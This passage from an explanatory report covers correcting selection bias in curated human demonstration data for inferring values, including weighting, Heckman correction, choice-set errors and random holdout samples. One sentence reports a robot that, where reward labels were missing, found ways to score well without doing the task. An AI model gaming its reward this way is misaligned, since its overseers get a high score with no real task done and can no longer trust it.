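Weighting also works when retention depends on the circumstances as well as the choice, a case that adjusting a constant can't correct. Out of 100 recordings of dirty counters, the reviewer who especially disliked ignored spills keeps 54 of the 60 with wiping and 4 of the 40 without. Dividing the 4 by their retention rate of 0.1 restores the 40, but those four recordings then carry 40% of the weight. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 58 remaining recordings give only about as much information as 21 unweighted ones. The resulting estimate has high variance, which *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes as a known weakness of the method in recommender systems. Some developers cap the largest weights,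 which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

The method also depends heavily on accurate retention probabilities. Suppose an analyst assumes that the reviewer kept 60% of the clips without wiping, but the true figure is 30%. The correction then scales the 18 clips up to 30 instead of 60, and the inferred gap is ln(40/30), or +0.29, when the true gap is −0.41. A retention ratio that is wrong by a factor of two always shifts the gap by ln 2, or 0.69, which here is enough to leave the preference reversed. The guide to choicer recommends refitting the model with a range of plausible population shares, because the software treats the shares it receives as exact.

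Reweighting cannot restore a kind of clip that the reviewer never kept. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling such gaps with expert judgement. They studied a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose data include what later happened to a child only if a call worker decided to investigate. If workers would almost never investigate a kind of call, the researchers treated the decision not to investigate as correct and added it to the training data. This improved predictions on partly artificial data but made no difference to overall accuracy on the real records, where workers dismissed few calls with such confidence.

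The proposal assumes that experts who agree are right, so it would be risky to apply it to deleted demonstrations. If every reviewer deletes clips in which an operator stops packing because a child reaches in, their agreement is evidence of what reviewers want in the dataset, not evidence that operators think they should keep packing.

### Selection on things the dataset doesn't record

Weights can account only for differences that someone recorded. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how much weighting can miss, using language models instead of people. They edited steps in a model's written reasoning about arithmetic problems and checked whether its answer changed as it should. A program could compute the right answer to every edited problem, so they could score all 1,000. Counting only the problems the model had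 originally solved raised its score by 7.4 percentage points.

They also derive a formula for the error that applies to any filtered rate:

error = covariance of the behaviour and being kept / share kept

In the kitchen example this is 0.144/0.54, or 27 percentage points, the difference between 67% and 40%. In Pan and Pan's experiment, difficulty, measured by the number of arithmetic operations in a problem, accounted for only 43% of the gap, so weighting by it would have left much of the error in place. They recommend measuring every record where possible.

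In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction for selection on unrecorded factors. It fits two equations together, one for whether a record enters the dataset and one for the outcome, and allows their error terms to be correlated. If both error terms are normally distributed, the average outcome among the records that remain is

true average + ρσλ, where λ = φ(z)/Φ(z)

Here σ is the spread of the outcome, and ρ is the correlation between the unrecorded influences on the outcome and on selection. Φ(z) is the retention probability, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.

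Suppose reviewers favour clips of people who seem conscientious, and such people scrub pans for longer, but the dataset doesn't record conscientiousness. Suppose also that scrubbing times within each kind of clip have a standard deviation (σ) of 10 seconds, and that their correlation (ρ) with the unrecorded factors behind reviewers' choices is 0.5. The average scrubbing time is then about 1 second too long for a kind of clip that reviewers keep 90% of the time, and 5.8 seconds too long for a kind they keep 30% of the time. Weighting doesn't help, because the clips kept within each kind still come disproportionately from people who scrub for longer. Heckman's method estimates this excess and subtracts it.

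To do this reliably, the method needs an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether a record is kept but doesn't affect the outcome. Randomly assigning clips to strict and lenient reviewers would provide one. The method also needs some information about the rejected clips, such as the task and the reviewer.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) compared the methods in a simulation with a very strong hidden correlation (ρ = 0.9). The table covers the situations that selection had made rare in the training data. The outcome noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the intervals were meant to contain 90% of true outcomes.

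| Method | Average error | True outcomes inside the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.441 | 64.4% |
| Weighting with the exact retention probabilities | 0.678 | 43.1% |
| Heckman correction with an instrument | 0.002 | 88.9% |
| Heckman correction without an instrument | 0.778 | 40.3% |

Weighting did worse than no correction because it gave the most influence to rare records that had survived only thanks to unusual hidden factors. The Heckman correction also failed without an instrument. A second version of it, again without an instrument, covered 84.7% of outcomes, but only because its intervals were so wide, and its average error was still 0.582.

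The Heckman correction had an advantage in the simulation because Howe generated the data with the normally distributed errors that the correction assumes. Howe also tested it on real house prices and wine ratings, after removing half the records using a rule that depended partly on hidden factors. In the situations the rule had made rare, the Heckman correction gave better-calibrated intervals than every method except one trained on the complete data. When selection depended only on recorded factors, weighting was reliable and simpler.

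### Why choices need a different correction

Scrubbing time is continuous, but much of the evidence about values comes from choices between options. Heckman's correction doesn't carry over directly to the logit model of such choices, because it relies on correlated normal errors, whereas the errors in a logit model are independent of each other and follow a different distribution.

Trudy Ann Cameron and Joe Mitchell-Nelson propose an alternative in a chapter of *Essays on Development and Health Economics* (Mitchell-Nelson, 2022). Their example is a survey about climate policy. People who trust science may be more willing both to answer it and to pay for lower emissions, so the answers would overstate what the public would pay. Cameron and Mitchell-Nelson model the decision to answer as one more choice by the same person. They let the tendency to respond and the weights on costs and benefits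 differ from person to person, and estimate how these vary together. They can then use that pattern to infer what the people who didn't respond would have chosen.

In a simulation with 20,000 invited people, about half responded. The true median willingness to pay for a unit of benefit was 0.997. Among respondents it was 1.072, and the correction brought it down to 1.003. But the correction hardly improved the estimate of how much people value having any policy at all. The true value was 0.201, the estimate from respondents was 0.172, and the corrected estimate was 0.174. This is a serious weakness for demonstrations, because a filter like the tidy-minded reviewer's distorts this kind of baseline taste. The correction also took almost 22 hours to compute, compared with 0.29 seconds for an ordinary logit.

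The model describes people who decide whether to take part, so it could help with volunteers who choose to film their chores. It would need a different selection equation if a reviewer accepted some of a person's clips and rejected others. Cameron and Mitchell-Nelson suggest creating an instrument by randomising how people are invited, for example by varying the payment, the day or the number of reminders. A company that recruits people to film themselves could do the same.

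Hidden information can also distort estimates of how good an option is. *Full-Information Selection Bias Correction for Discrete Choice Models with Observation-Conditional Regressors* (2023) studies models that evaluate each option using only data from the occasions when someone chose it. If drivers take a shortcut only when they can see that it is clear, their recorded trips make the shortcut look faster than it would be for everyone else.

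### Options the person never considered

A system can also infer the wrong values because it misjudges which options the person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger one. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packets, it infers that they prefer to pay more for fewer peanuts.

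The researchers simulated such errors in small gridworlds containing lava. For each kind of error, they ran 24 trials and measured how much reward a robot lost by using the wrong list of options instead of the right one.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Who considered the best option | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Has extra options | Both | −0.04 |
| Lacks some options | Both | 0.04 |
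| Has extra options and lacks others | Both | −0.001 |
| Has extra options | Only the robot | 0.228 |
| Has extra options and lacks others | Only the robot | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. In these cases, the person picks the best of several bad options, but that option happens to be the worst one on the robot's list. The robot then infers roughly the opposite of what the person wants. The paper suggests that developers who are unsure should give the robot a longer list, which makes this reversal less likely.

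A long list isn't always safe, however. In the experiment where simulated people considered only paths that ended at the goal, the robot's list already included those paths. The best path avoided the lava but never reached the goal, so the simulated person showed a long path that crossed some lava. The robot lost 0.666 because it assumed the person had rejected the safer path.

When curation removes every demonstration of an option, that option should also be removed from the list of choices the system assumes the demonstrators had. If reviewers removed every clip in which an operator stopped for a child, a system that still lists stopping as an option infers that operators would never stop. Taking stopping off the list avoids that conclusion. Under noisily rational choice, the odds between the remaining options don't depend on the missing one, so the system can still compare them, but it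 has to learn the value of stopping from another source.

### Learning people's biases from data

A developer could try to learn how people choose instead of assuming it. A basic obstacle to doing this from behaviour alone is that, as Shah and colleagues explain, any behaviour fits any reward function if the person's way of planning can be anything. For example, someone who skilfully pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always takes the worst action for achieving it.

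They therefore assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and gave the system 7,000 examples along with each demonstrator's reward function. The simulated demonstrators included short-sighted, overconfident and erratic ones. The system used what it learned about their planning to infer rewards in 1,000 new tasks. Acting on those inferred rewards earned, on average, 89.5% of the maximum possible reward. The same network earned 79.7% when the researchers trained it to assume noisily rational demonstrators and 67.0% when they trained it to assume perfect ones. A version that was given no reward functions, but started from the assumption that demonstrators plan well, earned 86.4%. Without that starting assumption, it earned 2.6%.

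Shah and colleagues were nevertheless discouraged, because the neural network planned imprecisely. With perfect demonstrators, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the network 86.9%. Their results across all twelve kinds of demonstrator are somewhat more favorable to learning, though. The exact planner averaged only 71.9%, because it failed almost completely with two of the erratic kinds.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On Shah and colleagues' test, this came close to the maximum with every kind of demonstrator. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance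 to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots that imitated the gestures made no progress.

The method could in principle learn to correct for filtering or performing, as long as its training examples were filtered or performed in the same way as the recordings it later interprets. But it needs many examples. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. With other flawed demonstrations of the same task, performance fell from 78% to 2% when the researchers cut this to 80 tasks with 100 labels each. Where the labels missed some situations, the robot sometimes found ways to score well without doing the task.

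True rewards are harder to get for real people. A researcher can pay someone to move a cup to a marked spot and so know that person's goal, but nobody can look up how much the person values a clean counter at home. Both studies used simulated behaviour, so they don't show whether the approach works with people.

### Keeping a random sample

Weighting cannot recover behavior that nobody recorded. In the kitchen example, correct weights bring the share of wiping back down from 67% to 40%, but the person wipes only 30% of the time off camera. The remaining error of 0.44 in log-odds is present in the full set of clips, including those the reviewer deleted, so correcting it requires changing how people collect the data.

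The easiest useful step is to set aside a random sample of recordings before anyone reviews them, and keep all of it. A sample of 500 independent clips is enough to estimate a true rate of 40% to within about 4 percentage points. That margin is about 0.18 in log-odds, which is small compared with the 1.10 that the reviewer added.

Reviewers can then judge the same 500 clips as usual. In the example, they would keep about 180 of the 200 clips with wiping and 90 of the other 300. The retention ratio is therefore about 3, and very likely between 2.5 and 3.6. The developer can use this ratio to weight a dataset of millions of clips and no longer has to guess the probabilities, which was the main problem with weighting.

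*Using Auxiliary Population Samples for Sample-Selection Correction*, by Cameron and Kolstoe, studies members of eBird, a project to which volunteer birdwatchers send their sightings. Cameron and Kolstoe surveyed the general population about its involvement with eBird, used the answers to model who gets involved, and applied that model to correct a separate survey of members. A company that pays people to film chores could similarly survey people who never signed up.

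If a random sample of 500 clips all come from ten people whose habits differ, it might give the developer no more information than 85 independent clips, and the margin of error grows to about 10 points. Detecting rare behaviour takes a much larger sample. If only 0.5% of drivers stop fully at stop signs, 500 clips have an 8% chance of containing no full stop. The sample also can't include the soups that people never filmed because they expected a rejection.

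### Logging rejections and recording for longer

A log of rejected clips takes little effort to keep and makes several other corrections possible. It should give the task, the reviewer, the reason for rejection and what the person did. The reason helps separate faults such as a dead battery from matters of taste, but it can mislead. Rejecting clips for a "blocked lens", for example, sounds neutral but removes steamy dishes more often than dry ones. A log can also preserve evidence from footage that a company has to delete. For example, it can record that a worker put down a knife because a child came near, without keeping images of the child.

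Longer recording gives people time to get used to the camera. If they do so about as quickly as the outpatient clinicians got used to a researcher, a developer could leave out each person's first dozen clips when inferring values. The developer would then have to pay for clips it doesn't use or record fewer people.

### A comparison group that doesn't know the purpose

To measure how much people change their behaviour for an AI, researchers can compare people who know their recordings will train an AI with people who don't. Treiman and colleagues did this with the ultimatum game. With 500 independent clips in each group, if a behaviour appeared in 40% of one group's clips and 30% of the other's, the difference would be clearly larger than expected by chance. Both groups would know about the camera, so researchers would still need a record from before it was installed to measure the effect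 of being filmed.

The difficulty is consent, which the textile worker in Karur had no real chance to withhold. In a fairer design, researchers would tell volunteers beforehand that a camera will record them and that some of them won't learn the exact purpose until the study ends. They would then explain it to everyone and let people withdraw their recordings before anyone uses them. Researchers should enroll only people who accept these terms, and choose at random which of them learn the purpose at the start.

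This design can introduce a new selection bias, because people who object to training robots may withdraw and may also behave differently from the rest. Researchers should at least report how many people withdrew from each group. A few hundred volunteers would be enough to estimate the effect, so researchers don't need to keep a whole workforce uninformed.

The table matches each distortion with the most promising correction, including some that earlier sections cover.

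| Distortion | Correction | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers drop some kinds of clip more than others | Weight by inverse retention probability | Accurate retention rates, and some surviving clips of every kind | Established theory (Manski and Lerman) and simulation (choicer) |
| Nobody knows the retention rates | Random sample from before review | A few hundred independent clips, more for rare behaviour | Standard sampling theory |
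| Hidden factors affect selection and a continuous outcome | Heckman correction | An instrument and information about rejected records | Simulation, and real data with artificial selection (Howe) |
| Hidden factors affect who takes part and what they choose | Joint model of participation and choice | An instrument and information about people who declined | Simulation, with one baseline preference left uncorrected (Mitchell-Nelson) |
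| The system misjudges which options people considered | Longer list if unsure, shorter list if reviewers deleted an option | Knowledge of what people noticed and what reviewers removed | Small gridworlds for the longer list, algebra for the shorter one |
| People plan in biased ways | Learn the bias, or go straight from behaviour to rewards | Many examples with known rewards | Simulated behaviour only (Shah and colleagues; Schwarzer and colleagues) |
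| Failures or crashes are missing | Add failed attempts or accident video | Suitable recordings, and a method that doesn't simply copy them | Better robot control and crash prediction, but little evidence about inferred values |
| People exaggerate in order to teach | Model the intent to teach | A good estimate of who is teaching | Clear gains in simulation, none with real teachers |
| People perform for the camera | Longer recording, or a record from before filming | Time, or an older source of data | Studies of clinics and hospitals, not of filmed demonstrations |
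| People act differently because an AI will learn from them | Comparison group that doesn't know the purpose | Consent to a delayed explanation | Experiments with money games |
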